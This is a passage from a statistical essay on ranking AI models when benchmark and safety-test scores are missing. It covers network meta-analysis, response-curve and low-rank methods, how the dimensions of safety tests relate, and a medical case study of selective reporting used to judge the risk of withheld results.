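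Links between questions have the opposite effect and make scores less precise. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found evidence of local dependence, meaning that answers to some questions remain related even after allowing for the abilities being measured. If the 400 questions came in groups of five, with each group about one passage, and answers within a group had a correlation of 0.3, each score's standard error would be 3 points instead of 2. An analyst can estimate both effects from question-by-question results, but not from published totals.

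### Network meta-analyses of language models

Researchers have applied the method to language models, but apparently only on medical questions. There seems to be no published network meta-analysis of general AI benchmarks or safety tests.

*Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 168 studies published up to October 2024. In the 105 studies that covered questions with fixed answers, ChatGPT-4o had the highest SUCRA (0.921). Aeyeconsult, a chatbot for eye medicine built on GPT-4, scored nearly the same (0.919). Its rank appears to depend on one study by its own developers, so it may partly reflect thin evidence, and a lead on eye questions may not carry over to the rest of medicine.

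Other rankings are hard to believe. GPT-3 (0.770) ranked above the much newer Claude 3 Opus (0.737), and Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.245) ranked below Bard (0.444), Google's earlier chatbot. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer versions may have ranked lower because fewer studies included them.

Node-splitting found significant disagreement for three pairs on these questions. Two of them compared a chatbot with "people", a category that could include anyone from students to specialists, much like the problem of the weekly and monthly dietitian. A few significant results could arise by chance when testing many pairs, but the evidence of disagreement for Bing Chat versus people was strong (p = 0.004).

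In *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) combined 41 studies. Eighteen of these tested only one model, so they can't be used to compare models within a study. The paper's headline accuracies, led by 95.4% for OpenAI's o1, still pool each model's results across whichever exams it took. Pooling put o1 12.7 points ahead of GPT-4, nearly the same as the network estimate of 12.8, but it exaggerated GPT-3.5's deficit against GPT-4 by about 4 points (26.4, compared with a network estimate of 22.6).

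The results support placing both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 above GPT-4 on these exams, but not choosing between them. In the network, o1 led GPT-4 by 12.8 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 20.6) and DeepSeek-R1 led it by 10.7 (1.9 to 19.4). The two leaders had only two evaluations each, compared with 45 for GPT-4. When Kasagga and colleagues adjusted for the type of exam, DeepSeek-R1 moved narrowly ahead, leading GPT-4 by 12.7 points to o1's 12.1. Even then, they attributed about 88% of the remaining variation between results to real differences rather than chance. They reported no test of whether direct and indirect evidence agreed.

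## Placing scores from different tests on one scale

Network meta-analysis subtracts one test score from another, so it treats all one-point differences as equal. This assumption is inaccurate near the ends of the scale. A model that improves from 96% to 98% halves its errors, while one that improves from 50% to 52% reduces them by only 4%. Many methods for score tables with gaps therefore convert the scores before comparing them. A common choice is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes about 2 and 98% becomes about 3.9.

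The choice of scale affects the result. In the invented table, B leads C on T1 by 4 points and C leads D by 4, but in log-odds those gaps are 0.45 and 0.33. If the analyst fits the additive model to the log-odds of the seven published scores, the order is still A, B, C, D, but A's lead over B shrinks from half of A's lead over C to about a quarter. (The invented scores add up exactly in percentage points, so the conversion does harm here. Few real tests behave that way near their ceilings.)

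### A response curve for each test

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each test a curve that turns ability into an expected score. Epoch AI uses the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. The log-odds of the expected score equal slope × (ability − difficulty). This is the additive model with one extra number per test, the slope, which stretches or compresses the scale. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

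| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

Suppose one model took only WeirdML and scored 39%, while another took only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. Reading each test's curve backwards, from score to the common scale, puts the models at 140 and 150, so the second is 10 points ahead although they share no test. Other models that took both tests, or a longer chain of models and tests, make this comparison possible by showing how the two curves line up. Without such a link, the comparison graph would be split and the 10-point gap would be arbitrary.

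Estimating the slopes also requires data. In the invented table, the additive model has six unknowns once the average ability is set to zero, and seven scores are enough to estimate them. Response curves add three slopes. Fixing the size of a unit by convention removes one unknown, which leaves eight unknowns and seven scores, so many different sets of abilities would fit the scores perfectly.

Ho and colleagues fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer results. They used least squares with a penalty on large values. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one.

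Epoch AI's current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best fit. Its priors for ability and difficulty are wide and flat, so they don't pull a poorly linked model towards the middle of the ranking, as a penalty can, and the model should get a wide interval. It also estimates the typical size of the slopes and noise levels from all the tests together and uses this in their priors, which steadies the estimates for tests with few results.

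The new version also treats scores near 0% or 100% differently. Its noise has standard deviation

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ is the test's noise level at 50%. This noise shrinks towards the ends of the scale, but the curve flattens there even faster, so a score of 98% gives an estimate of ability about 3.6 times less precise than a score of 50%. That helps explain why the index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

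For each model, Epoch AI publishes the average of its plausible ability scores and a 90% interval. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. To judge whether two other models differ in ability, an analyst needs the interval for their difference, which their separate intervals don't provide.

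In the original version, the curves explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures describe scores the method had already used. Ho and colleagues also checked the ability estimates against an outside measure, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. They fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of task length on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where ability explained 85% of the variation. The science test GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

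The curves are least reliable for new, hard tests. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the results lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of such tests. The method also represents each model's ability as a single number, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

### Filling the gaps with two factors

BenchPress, the score-prediction system by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, allows each model a little more variety. It fills every empty cell in five steps.

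1. Convert percentage scores to log-odds.
2. Rescale each test so that its published results have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Give each model an offset based on its average on this scale, and each test an offset too.
4. Explain what is left with two factors. Each model gets two numbers, u₁ and u₂, each test gets v₁ and v₂, and the correction for a cell is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.
5. Convert the total back to a score.

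To find the factors, the program holds the tests' numbers fixed and solves for the models' numbers by penalised least squares. It then holds the models' numbers fixed, solves for the tests' numbers, and repeats both steps. It runs this procedure from several random starting points and averages the results.

The offset in step 3 is still an available-case average, although on a fairer scale. Rescaling removes the effect of a test's ease, but also the effect of how strong the models that took it are. A model's offset is therefore too high if its rivals on those tests were mostly weak, and too low if they were all among the strongest. The two factors have to correct this bias.

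Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because a related completion method predicted hidden scores best with two. They also looked at parts of the table with no missing scores, where one factor explained 78% to 90% of the variation and two explained 91% to 98%. These parts are small, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on 13, and small tables need few factors anyway. The first factor tracks general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The second separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and agentic search.

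In the main accuracy check, half of each model's scores were repeatedly hidden and predicted from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points. Several other methods did about as well, though some left up to 40% of the cells blank. GPT-5.5, given the scores of five similar models, had a median error of 4.7 points when model and benchmark names were hidden. Its median error was 3.5 points when the names were shown, possibly because it remembered some leaderboard results.

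For ranking, getting the order right matters more than the size of the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared pairs of models on the same benchmark and checked whether the predicted order was right. At least one score in each pair was predicted.

| True gap between the models | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Any gap above zero | 83.8% |
| At least 1 point | 86.3% |
| At least 2 points | 88.0% |
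| At least 5 points | 92.1% |

The 92.1% figure excludes close pairs, which are often the ones people need a ranking to order. The number of pairs in each row allows a rough estimate of accuracy on these pairs. If the percentages were overall rates (they are medians across benchmarks), pairs less than 5 points apart would be in the right order only about 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

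A stricter test trained BenchPress only on earlier models and had it predict the scores of 27 newly released ones. The median error was 9.2 points with one of the new model's scores revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures exaggerate the improvement because they count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are revealed, the median error over all 25 is the third smallest of the 15 real errors.

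Sparser tables are harder to complete. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested low-rank completion, the family of methods that includes BenchPress, on 18 tasks from the HELM suite. The mean error was 10.5 points with 93 models and half the task results, and 20.8 with ten models and a fifth of the results. In the sparser case, their own method, which also compares the text of the models' answers, reduced the error to 17.1. These mean errors are not directly comparable with BenchPress's 4.6, which is a median and so gives less weight to large misses.

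### Turning scores into ranks

Another approach keeps only the order of the models on each test, so differences in score scale don't matter. The method of Himmi and colleagues (2023, presented at a conference in 2024), described in the first section, is an example. Adding up the average positions it gives each model across tests is a Borda count, an old voting method.

The average positions have a simple formula. If k of n models have results on a test, the model in r-th place among them gets position

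r × (n + 1) / (k + 1)

and every model without a result gets (n + 1)/2, the middle of the ranking. On T1 in the invented table, B, C and D get positions 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75, and A, whose score is missing, gets 2.5.

Assigning the middle position to missing results lets developers of weak models improve their ranking by publishing less. In the invented table, D comes last with a total of 8.75, behind C with 8.33 (lower is better). If D's developer withdrew the model's only published score, D would get 2.5 on every test, for a total of 7.5, and would tie with B for second place. A real leaderboard would probably leave out a model with no results, but developers would still have an incentive to withhold scores on any test where they expect their model to finish in the bottom half.

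ONEBench, which Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, introduced, doesn't give missing results a position at all. It breaks benchmarks into individual questions and ranks the models that answered each one. It then fits a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. If three models have strengths γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃, the chance that they finish in that order is

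γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃) × γ₂/(γ₂ + γ₃)

Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that models with strengths of 3, 2 and 1 rank in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one in three. The formula for each question includes only the models that answered it. As with Bradley–Terry, the strengths are determined only if chains of results link every pair of models in both directions.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on four leaderboards, two for language models and two for models that also handle images. The fitted rankings agreed closely with rankings by average score, even with up to 95% of the measurements missing. But each measurement is a model's answer to a single question. If 95% of the answers are missing from a pool of 100,000 questions, each model still has 5,000, which could cover every subject. The same share missing from a table of test scores may leave a model with results from only two or three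 tests.

They treat the average score on the original leaderboard as the truth, acknowledging that this is not ideal but that real data offer nothing better. The theory behind the method's efficiency also assumes that the models to compare are picked uniformly at random, which isn't how developers choose what to report.

### When several tests measure the same thing

None of these methods automatically stops a popular kind of test from dominating the ranking. Lin and Lin report that, according to Ho and colleagues' own analysis, splitting one benchmark into two entries of similar difficulty could roughly double its influence in the original Epoch model. Real leaderboards have milder versions of this problem. For example, the OpenVLM Leaderboard's average includes both MathVista and MMStar, a test of visual questions that takes 345 of its 1,500 items from MathVista.

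Lin and Lin's method, Balance of Benchmarks, fits a response curve to each test and gives less weight to tests that resemble many others. A language model turns each test's description into a list of numbers, and the distance d between two lists measures how different the descriptions are. Each test's crowding is

crowding = sum over all tests of e^(−d²/(2h²))

where h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. A test's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its crowding. The sum includes the test itself, at distance zero, so a test with no neighbours has a crowding of 1. If someone adds four exact copies, all five entries have a crowding of 5 and a weight of 1/5, and together they count as one test.

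Lin and Lin checked this by adding four copies of a benchmark to WildScores and refitting the ranking of 354 model configurations. The weights made the ranking much more stable when the copies were complete, but the benefit disappeared when the copies covered only a few of the models. At 25% coverage, the weighted ranking moved slightly more than the equally weighted one.

The weights cause this problem, because a model with results on the original and r of the four copies gets only (1 + r)/5 of a test's weight for that ability. The effect was worst for models with few results. Models with three to nine results moved 0.18 places more than they did under equal weights, while those with at least 30 moved 0.10 places less.

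Calculating crowding separately for each model, over only the tests that it has results for, restores the full weight.

| Share of the original's results that each copy has | Equal weights | One weight per test | Weights for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

The table shows the average number of places that models moved, and the separate weights beat equal weights in all 80 scenarios it covers. Individual models can move much further than the average, and under the original scheme one moved 44 places after exact copies were added.

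The weighting makes the ranking more stable, but Lin and Lin found little evidence that it makes the ranking more accurate. On hidden benchmarks, the original scheme and equal weights did about equally well. The weights also depend on the tests' descriptions, but on a separate set of older tests, the similarity of two tests' descriptions was barely related to whether the same models did unexpectedly well or badly on both. Two tests with similar descriptions can therefore provide different information, and sharing one weight between them discards some of it.

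### What hiding published scores cannot show

BenchPress's 4.6 points, ONEBench's 95% and Lin and Lin's accuracy checks all come from hiding or removing recorded results. They measure how well a method recovers scores like the published ones, not how well it would recover scores that developers withheld because they were bad.

Testing a method on published scores held out of training can overstate its accuracy if developers withhold low scores. Suppose models' scores scatter around their predictions with a standard deviation of 7 points, which gives a median error of 4.7, about the same as BenchPress's. If developers withhold every score more than 5 points below its prediction, about 24% of all scores will be missing. A method trained on the rest would predict scores 2.8 points higher on average. Its median error on held-out published scores would fall to 3.8 points, making it look more accurate,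 but the withheld scores would be about 12 points below its predictions on average.

The developers of these methods acknowledge parts of this problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the usual guarantees for low-rank completion assume the gaps are random, whereas results are concentrated among popular models and benchmarks. They also say that BenchPress extrapolates from the public record and doesn't predict what a controlled rerun would find. Lin and Lin write, "Unreported outcomes may follow a different distribution."

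Lin and Lin also simulated selective reporting. They started with nearly complete results for 30 older models on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, and removed some either at random or depending on the scores. In the strongest version, a score one standard deviation above its test's average had about seven times as much weight in the draw as an average score. They also ran a version that favoured low scores. The table shows how many places the models moved, on average, from their positions in the ranking based on all the results.

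| Share of results kept | Random removal | Mostly low scores removed | Mostly high scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 25% | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

Removing a quarter of the results, mostly low ones, changed the ranking more than removing half at random. This comparison used the original weights, but equal weights lost about as much accuracy in the same tests. The simulation doesn't measure how selectively real developers report results, and Lin and Lin say the missing outcomes in WildScores remain unknown.

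Missing scores can reduce accuracy even when the pattern of gaps is unrelated to the scores. When Lin and Lin copied the pattern of filled and empty cells from WildScores onto the BIG-bench table, the average rank correlation with hidden tests fell from 0.23 to 0.08. Accuracy measured on a fuller table, or on one with scores deleted at random, may therefore overstate accuracy on the sparse tables compiled from developers' reports.

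### Whether safety fits on one scale

One or two factors describe capability fairly well because models good at one demanding task tend to be good at others. Scores on safety tests are much less correlated. Even in BenchPress's table, the benchmark named "Safety" is among the five most weakly related to the general factor.

The most direct evidence comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which estimated models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors were refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01), so a model's record of refusing harmful requests is almost no help in predicting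 whether it repeats common falsehoods.

Models that do well on some safety tests even tend to do badly on others. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. But each correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model that refuses almost everything can do well on the first two but will do badly on the third. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that a single safety ability can't summarise these benchmarks, although they can't clearly decide between two factors and three.

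Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar contrast between safety and capability tests. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models alike. Capability tests generally did. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated. They also predicted hidden answers on pairs of tests, giving each model either one ability for both tests or a separate ability for each. The table shows how much separate abilities improved AUC, a measure of how well predictions tell successes from failures (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

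| Pair of tests | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Weak agreement between tests with the same label means that a result on one may be poor evidence about a missing result on another. It doesn't prove that the tests are bad, since safety can depend on the task, the user and the standard applied, as Desai and colleagues point out. In their data, a shared score format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted agreement between tests better than a shared concept did.

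A test labeled as a safety test can also measure capability. On BBQ, a common test of social bias, the right answer is often that the passage doesn't give enough information. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a ranking that relied on it would partly measure reasoning ability.

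Safety benchmarks for agents, which use tools as well as answering questions, show the same lack of agreement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three of these benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent carries out harmful tasks, with a score of 0.89. It scored 0.32, the second lowest, on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and a statistical test for common factors supported none. Eighteen models are too few to rule such factors out, but small samples can also make unrelated measures look related. Two of the measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a strong trade-off, but +0.02 across all 18.

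Narrower kinds of safety may still fit on one scale. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a 2026 study of the MultiJail test, found strong evidence of a single dominant factor in how models refuse harmful requests across languages and types of harm. This is consistent with the other findings because every MultiJail item tests refusal. But even a refusal test can involve more than one factor. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses a three-factor model as its main description of HarmBench, with separate factors for standard, contextual and copyright requests.

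These differences affect predictions of missing scores. Epoch AI's current curves allow only positive slopes, so greater ability always means a higher expected score. If an analyst fitted them to safety tests, a strict model with published results only on refusal tests would get a high predicted score for answering harmless requests, although the correlation of about −0.7 points to a low one. BenchPress's factors can have either sign, so they can represent the trade-off, but only if enough models have results on both kinds of test.

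With two factors, the analyst also has to decide how to weight them. Suppose model X refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 50% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 85% and answers 90%. Y has the higher weighted average if refusing harmful requests gets less than 80% of the weight. More testing can't determine that weight, because it depends on how much harm someone will accept in exchange for a more useful model.

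Ranking models separately on refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness avoids that choice, but each ranking then needs its own connected set of results. The five safety results in the AI Index table couldn't connect seven models even when combined in one ranking.

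## Judging whether results are missing because of what they would show

Lin and Lin removed low scores from a nearly complete table, so they knew which scores were missing. An analyst working from published results has to judge whether a developer left a cell empty because of the score it would have shown. A small change to the invented table shows why the analyst can't tell from the published scores.

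Suppose D scored 94, 64 and 49 on T1, T2 and T3, instead of the original 84, 69 and 54. Its mean is still 69, so D is still the least safe of the four models, but it now does unusually well on T1. Its developer publishes only that score.

| Test | D's true score | Score under the additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 94 | 94 |
| T2 | 64 | 79 |
| T3 | 49 | 64 |
| Mean | 69 | 79 |

Judging by the other models' results, T1 is 15 points easier than T2 and 30 points easier than T3, so the fit predicts that D would score 79 on T2 and 64 on T3. That gives D an estimated mean of 79, between A's 81 and B's 77, so the least safe model ranks second. If the developer published all three scores, the same fit would rank D last, with a mean of 69.

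The residuals don't show the problem, because D has only one published score. Some value of D's ability will always match a single score exactly, so every residual in the table is still zero.

### Why published scores can't prove or rule out selection

A different model might have true scores of 94, 79 and 64 but a developer who could afford to run only T1. That model would deserve second place, but its row in the published table would be identical to D's, so nobody could tell the two apart using only the published scores.

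The same problem affects tables of any size. The joint probability of the published scores, the unseen scores and the pattern of gaps is the product of two factors:

P(published scores, gaps) × P(unseen scores, given published scores and gaps)

Published results are evidence only about the first factor, so the analyst has to assume something about the second. If results are missing at random, D's two missing scores should be near 79 and 64. The analyst could instead assume that withheld scores run 15 points lower. Both assumptions fit the published table equally well, and more published results would not help choose between them.

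With extra assumptions, an analyst can find signs of selective reporting. For example, if residuals would otherwise be symmetric around zero, a shortage of large negative ones suggests that developers are withholding low scores. But residuals can be asymmetric for other reasons, such as a ceiling on the scores, so the inference depends on whether the symmetry assumption is right.

Better evidence has to come from outside the table, for example from a register of the tests that developers ran. Medicine has had something close to such a register for some drugs.

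### Antidepressant trials with and without the hidden results

When a company applies to sell a new drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reanalyses the raw data from the drug's trials, using the methods the company set out beforehand. The FDA's reviews therefore include trials that never appeared in a journal. Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud (2012), in *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials*, used these reviews to measure how much selective reporting changes a ranking.

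Their data covered 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants against placebo, with 12,564 patients. Only 51 had published results, and the unpublished share ranged from none for fluoxetine to two-thirds for bupropion. They ran one network meta-analysis on the FDA's results for all 74 trials and another on the published results, then compared the estimates for all 66 pairs of drugs.

| | All registered trials | Published trials |
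|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a statistically significant difference | 2 | 9 |
| Pairs with a difference of moderate size (0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations) | 3 | 18 |

For 30 of the 66 pairs (45%), the two estimates differed by at least 100%, meaning the published estimate was either more than double the full one or had the opposite sign. In 13 pairs, the ranking of the two drugs reversed.

These percentages somewhat overstate the damage. Most of the drugs were close together in the full data, so even a small shift in the difference between two drugs could be a large percentage of it. Many of the 13 reversals probably involved drugs that even the full data couldn't separate. The rise from two significant differences to nine is more worrying, because it would lead readers to trust differences that the full data doesn't support.

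The chance of being the best drug changed too.

| Drug | All registered trials | Published trials |
|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine | 33.9% | 41.0% |
| Venlafaxine XR | 25.7% | 14.9% |
| Venlafaxine | 19.3% | 7.7% |
| Paroxetine CR | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Mirtazapine | 7.3% | 30.2% |

Paroxetine ranked first on the full data and tied for first with mirtazapine on the published data. The published results overstated the benefits of both versions of venlafaxine, but they overstated mirtazapine's more, so both versions of venlafaxine did worse when ranked on the published data.

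### When only one competitor is selective

Trinquart and colleagues then tested the effect of selective reporting on one drug at a time, using published results for that drug and FDA results for the other 11. When only mirtazapine was affected, its chance of being best rose to 80.6%.

The drugs' effects against placebo explain why this is so much higher than 30.2%. In separate analyses of each drug, mirtazapine's effect was 0.35 standard deviations in all its trials and 0.57 in the published ones, while paroxetine's was 0.42 and 0.59. Paroxetine is ahead by 0.07 when both effects come from all trials. It stays ahead by 0.02 when both come from published trials, because the exaggerations in the two effects partly cancel. Comparing mirtazapine's published effect with paroxetine's effect in all trials puts mirtazapine ahead by 0.15, because nothing offsets the exaggeration in mirtazapine's effect.

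In five of the 12 analyses, the affected drug rose to first place from a lower rank on the full data. Two of those drugs had ranked eighth. The top three changed in six analyses. Even a little suppression could be enough to change the ranking. Venlafaxine rose to first when only its results were reported selectively, though just one of its six trials was unpublished.

For AI, this means that a developer who publishes every result loses most when a rival publishes selectively. The bias in a particular comparison depends on how much more selective one developer is than the other, so evidence that selective reporting is widespread isn't enough for an analyst to tell which way the comparison is wrong.

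Unpublished trials caused only part of the distortion. Some journal articles reported a different analysis from the one the company had planned, for example by treating dropouts differently. When Trinquart and colleagues isolated each cause, estimates differed by at least 100% in 19 pairs for missing trials and in 21 pairs for changed analyses. A register that lists every trial would therefore leave much of the distortion in place.

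AI developers can make a similar change without leaving any cell empty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns against publishing results only for models with safeguards switched on. Such a model can look less dangerous than it would be if users got around the safeguards.

The antidepressant study is a single case, covering one type of drug and only placebo-controlled trials. Selective reporting can also make drugs look less effective than they are. Trinquart and colleagues note that for six other classes of drug, adding unpublished FDA data sometimes lowered estimates of effectiveness and sometimes raised them. The study does show that selective reporting can reorder a ranking even when the statistical model works as intended.

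### Two statistical checks on the same trials

Reviewers often use a funnel plot to look for suppressed trials. It plots each trial's effect against its precision. Results vary more among small trials than large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If companies hide small trials with disappointing results, one lower corner of the funnel will be empty.

Trinquart and colleagues drew these plots for the published trials of all 12 drugs. None looked asymmetrical, although 23 trials were missing. Each drug had at most ten published trials, too few for the plots to be a reliable check. Most pairs of AI models share fewer than ten tests.

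A second check compares the number of statistically significant results with the number expected. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* (Trinquart, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2014) assumes a plausible true effect for each drug and calculates each trial's chance of reaching significance. The sum of those chances is the expected number of significant results, and a much higher observed number suggests selection.

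| Antidepressant data | Significant results | Expected | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published trials | 41 | 35.3 | 0.05 |
| All registered trials | 38 | 34.5 | 0.24 |

At their chosen threshold of 0.10, the test flagged the published data but not the full data. The 51 published trials had more significant results than the FDA found in all 74, which again points to changed analyses as well as missing trials. But the expected numbers depend on the assumed effects. When the team took those effects from each drug's largest trial instead, the test flagged the full data too. They suggest this may not be a false alarm, since some bias could remain even in the FDA's data.

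Under the first set of assumptions, the test found no sign of selective reporting in published trials of antipsychotic drugs, although four of 24 registered trials were unpublished. The team concluded from simulations that a positive result raises the probability of selective reporting, but a negative result is not very informative.

AI tests have no standard threshold for success, so this check doesn't transfer directly. An analyst could count how often a developer's reported scores beat the leading rival's and compare that with the number a fitted model predicts. An excess would suggest that the developer chose favourable tests, without showing whether it had seen any bad results. (The next section covers statistical corrections, including some that researchers tried on these same antidepressant trials.)

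### ROB-MEN, a structured way to judge missing evidence

No statistic can settle whether results are missing because of what they would show, so reviewers of medical evidence use structured judgement. *ROB-MEN* (Chiocchia, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool for this, whose name stands for "risk of bias due to missing evidence in network meta-analysis". The tool rates each estimated difference between treatments, because a missing trial can matter greatly for one comparison and hardly at all for another.

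The reviewer first lists every pair of treatments and sorts them into three groups: pairs with results on the outcome of interest, pairs researchers compared only on other outcomes, and pairs nobody compared. For each pair, the reviewer then considers two ways evidence could be missing.

When a known study may have left out a result, the reviewer asks whether the omission was probably due to the result's size, direction or p-value, and whether enough information is missing to noticeably change the combined estimate. If both answers are yes, the reviewer records suspected bias and which treatment it favours.

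Whole studies may also be hidden. Warning signs include a failure to search for unpublished studies, a handful of early positive findings on a new drug, and earlier evidence of suppression. A tradition of registering trials in advance and unpublished data that agrees with the published data are both reassuring. For pairs with at least ten studies, the reviewer can add funnel plots and similar checks.

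Next, the reviewer calculates how much of each network estimate comes from suspect comparisons. In their examples, Chiocchia and colleagues called the contribution substantial if evidence favouring one treatment outweighed evidence favouring the other by at least 15 percentage points. The reviewer also checks whether smaller studies give more favourable results across the network.

*Semi-automated assessment of the risk of bias due to missing evidence* (Chiocchia, Holloway and Salanti, 2023) rates an estimate as high risk if suspect evidence contributes substantially in favour of one treatment and a second sign points the same way. The second sign can be an effect of study size or, for pairs with no available direct comparison, suspicion that someone withheld one. An estimate is at low risk if suspect evidence contributes little or balances out and there is no second sign. All other estimates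 are rated "some concerns".

An application to 18 antidepressants shows how much depends on judgement. Where the reviewers suspected hidden studies, they assumed that the bias would favour the newer drug, except for four drugs whose manufacturers had supplied all their unpublished data. For two pairs of drugs, funnel plots and related tests gave no reason for suspicion, but the reviewers still recorded suspected bias because they couldn't exclude hidden studies. Given the antidepressant comparison, it seems sensible to put the possibility of hidden studies ahead of the test results. Chiocchia and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective and call for research on whether different reviewers reach the same ones.

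### Adapting the questions to AI tests

Most of the questions need only small changes for AI models.

| Question in ROB-MEN | Version for AI safety tests |
|---|---|
| Which pairs have results on this outcome, on others only, or on none? | Which pairs of models share a safety test, share only capability tests, or share nothing? |
| Did a known study leave out a result because of what it showed? | Did the developer mention a test, or report it for the previous model, and then give no score? |
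| Would the missing results change the estimate? | How many results does the model have, and how different would the missing ones need to be? |
| Could whole studies be hidden? | Did the developer publish a test plan in advance, and has any outsider seen the unpublished results? |
| Do small studies favour one treatment? | Do developers' scores for their own models exceed outsiders' scores for the same models? |

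The last row differs most from the original. In medicine, the size of a trial is informative because small trials are easy to abandon. An AI test with few questions isn't necessarily easier to hide, so the source of a score is probably a better warning sign than its precision.

Suppose that, in the altered table, D's developer reported T2 and T3 for its previous model but not for this one. The analyst suspects bias in D's favour. A and D share no test, so their comparison is indirect, and about half of its weight comes from the suspect comparisons of D with B and C. The analyst also suspects that the developer hid a direct comparison of A and D on T2 or T3. Under the rule, D's estimated position relative to A is at high risk of bias.

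B and D share T1, so the second sign would have to come from the last row of the table. If no outsider has tested D, the analyst has nothing to compare, so the rating is only "some concerns". That seems too mild, since both comparisons depend on the same single score of 94. A reviewer can override the tool's rule and explain why, and this would be a good reason to do so. The comparison of A with B can keep a low rating if nothing else is suspect, because removing D would not change it.

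ROB-MEN can't be applied across a gap in the comparison graph. Chiocchia and colleagues advise assessing each connected part separately, so the tool would not work on the AI Index's safety table as a whole.

### Other explanations for a blank

Before suspecting concealment, an analyst should test more ordinary explanations. Each one predicts something that a reader can check.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
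|---|---|---|
| Cost | The developer skips expensive tests for all its models | It skipped a cheap test and ran a dearer one |
| Age of the test | The test appeared after the model's release | The developer ran it on an earlier model |
| Saturation | Several developers dropped the test once scores neared the maximum | Comparable models still score well below the maximum |
| Access | An outside evaluator couldn't use the model | The missing report is the developer's own |
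| Security | An outside body saw the result and confirms the reason for secrecy | The developer publishes favourable results from the same test |

Several of the signs in the last column together would justify a rating of suspected bias, but none of them proves that a developer hid a bad score. A developer might, for example, drop a test after finding errors in it.

When a test is saturated, whether a score is missing depends on its value, but unusually, the missing score is probably high. If a developer stops reporting a refusal test because its models always score 99%, treating the missing score as a failure would underrate them. Goldman (2025) reports in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that OpenAI gives saturation as a reason for regularly updating its safety tests.

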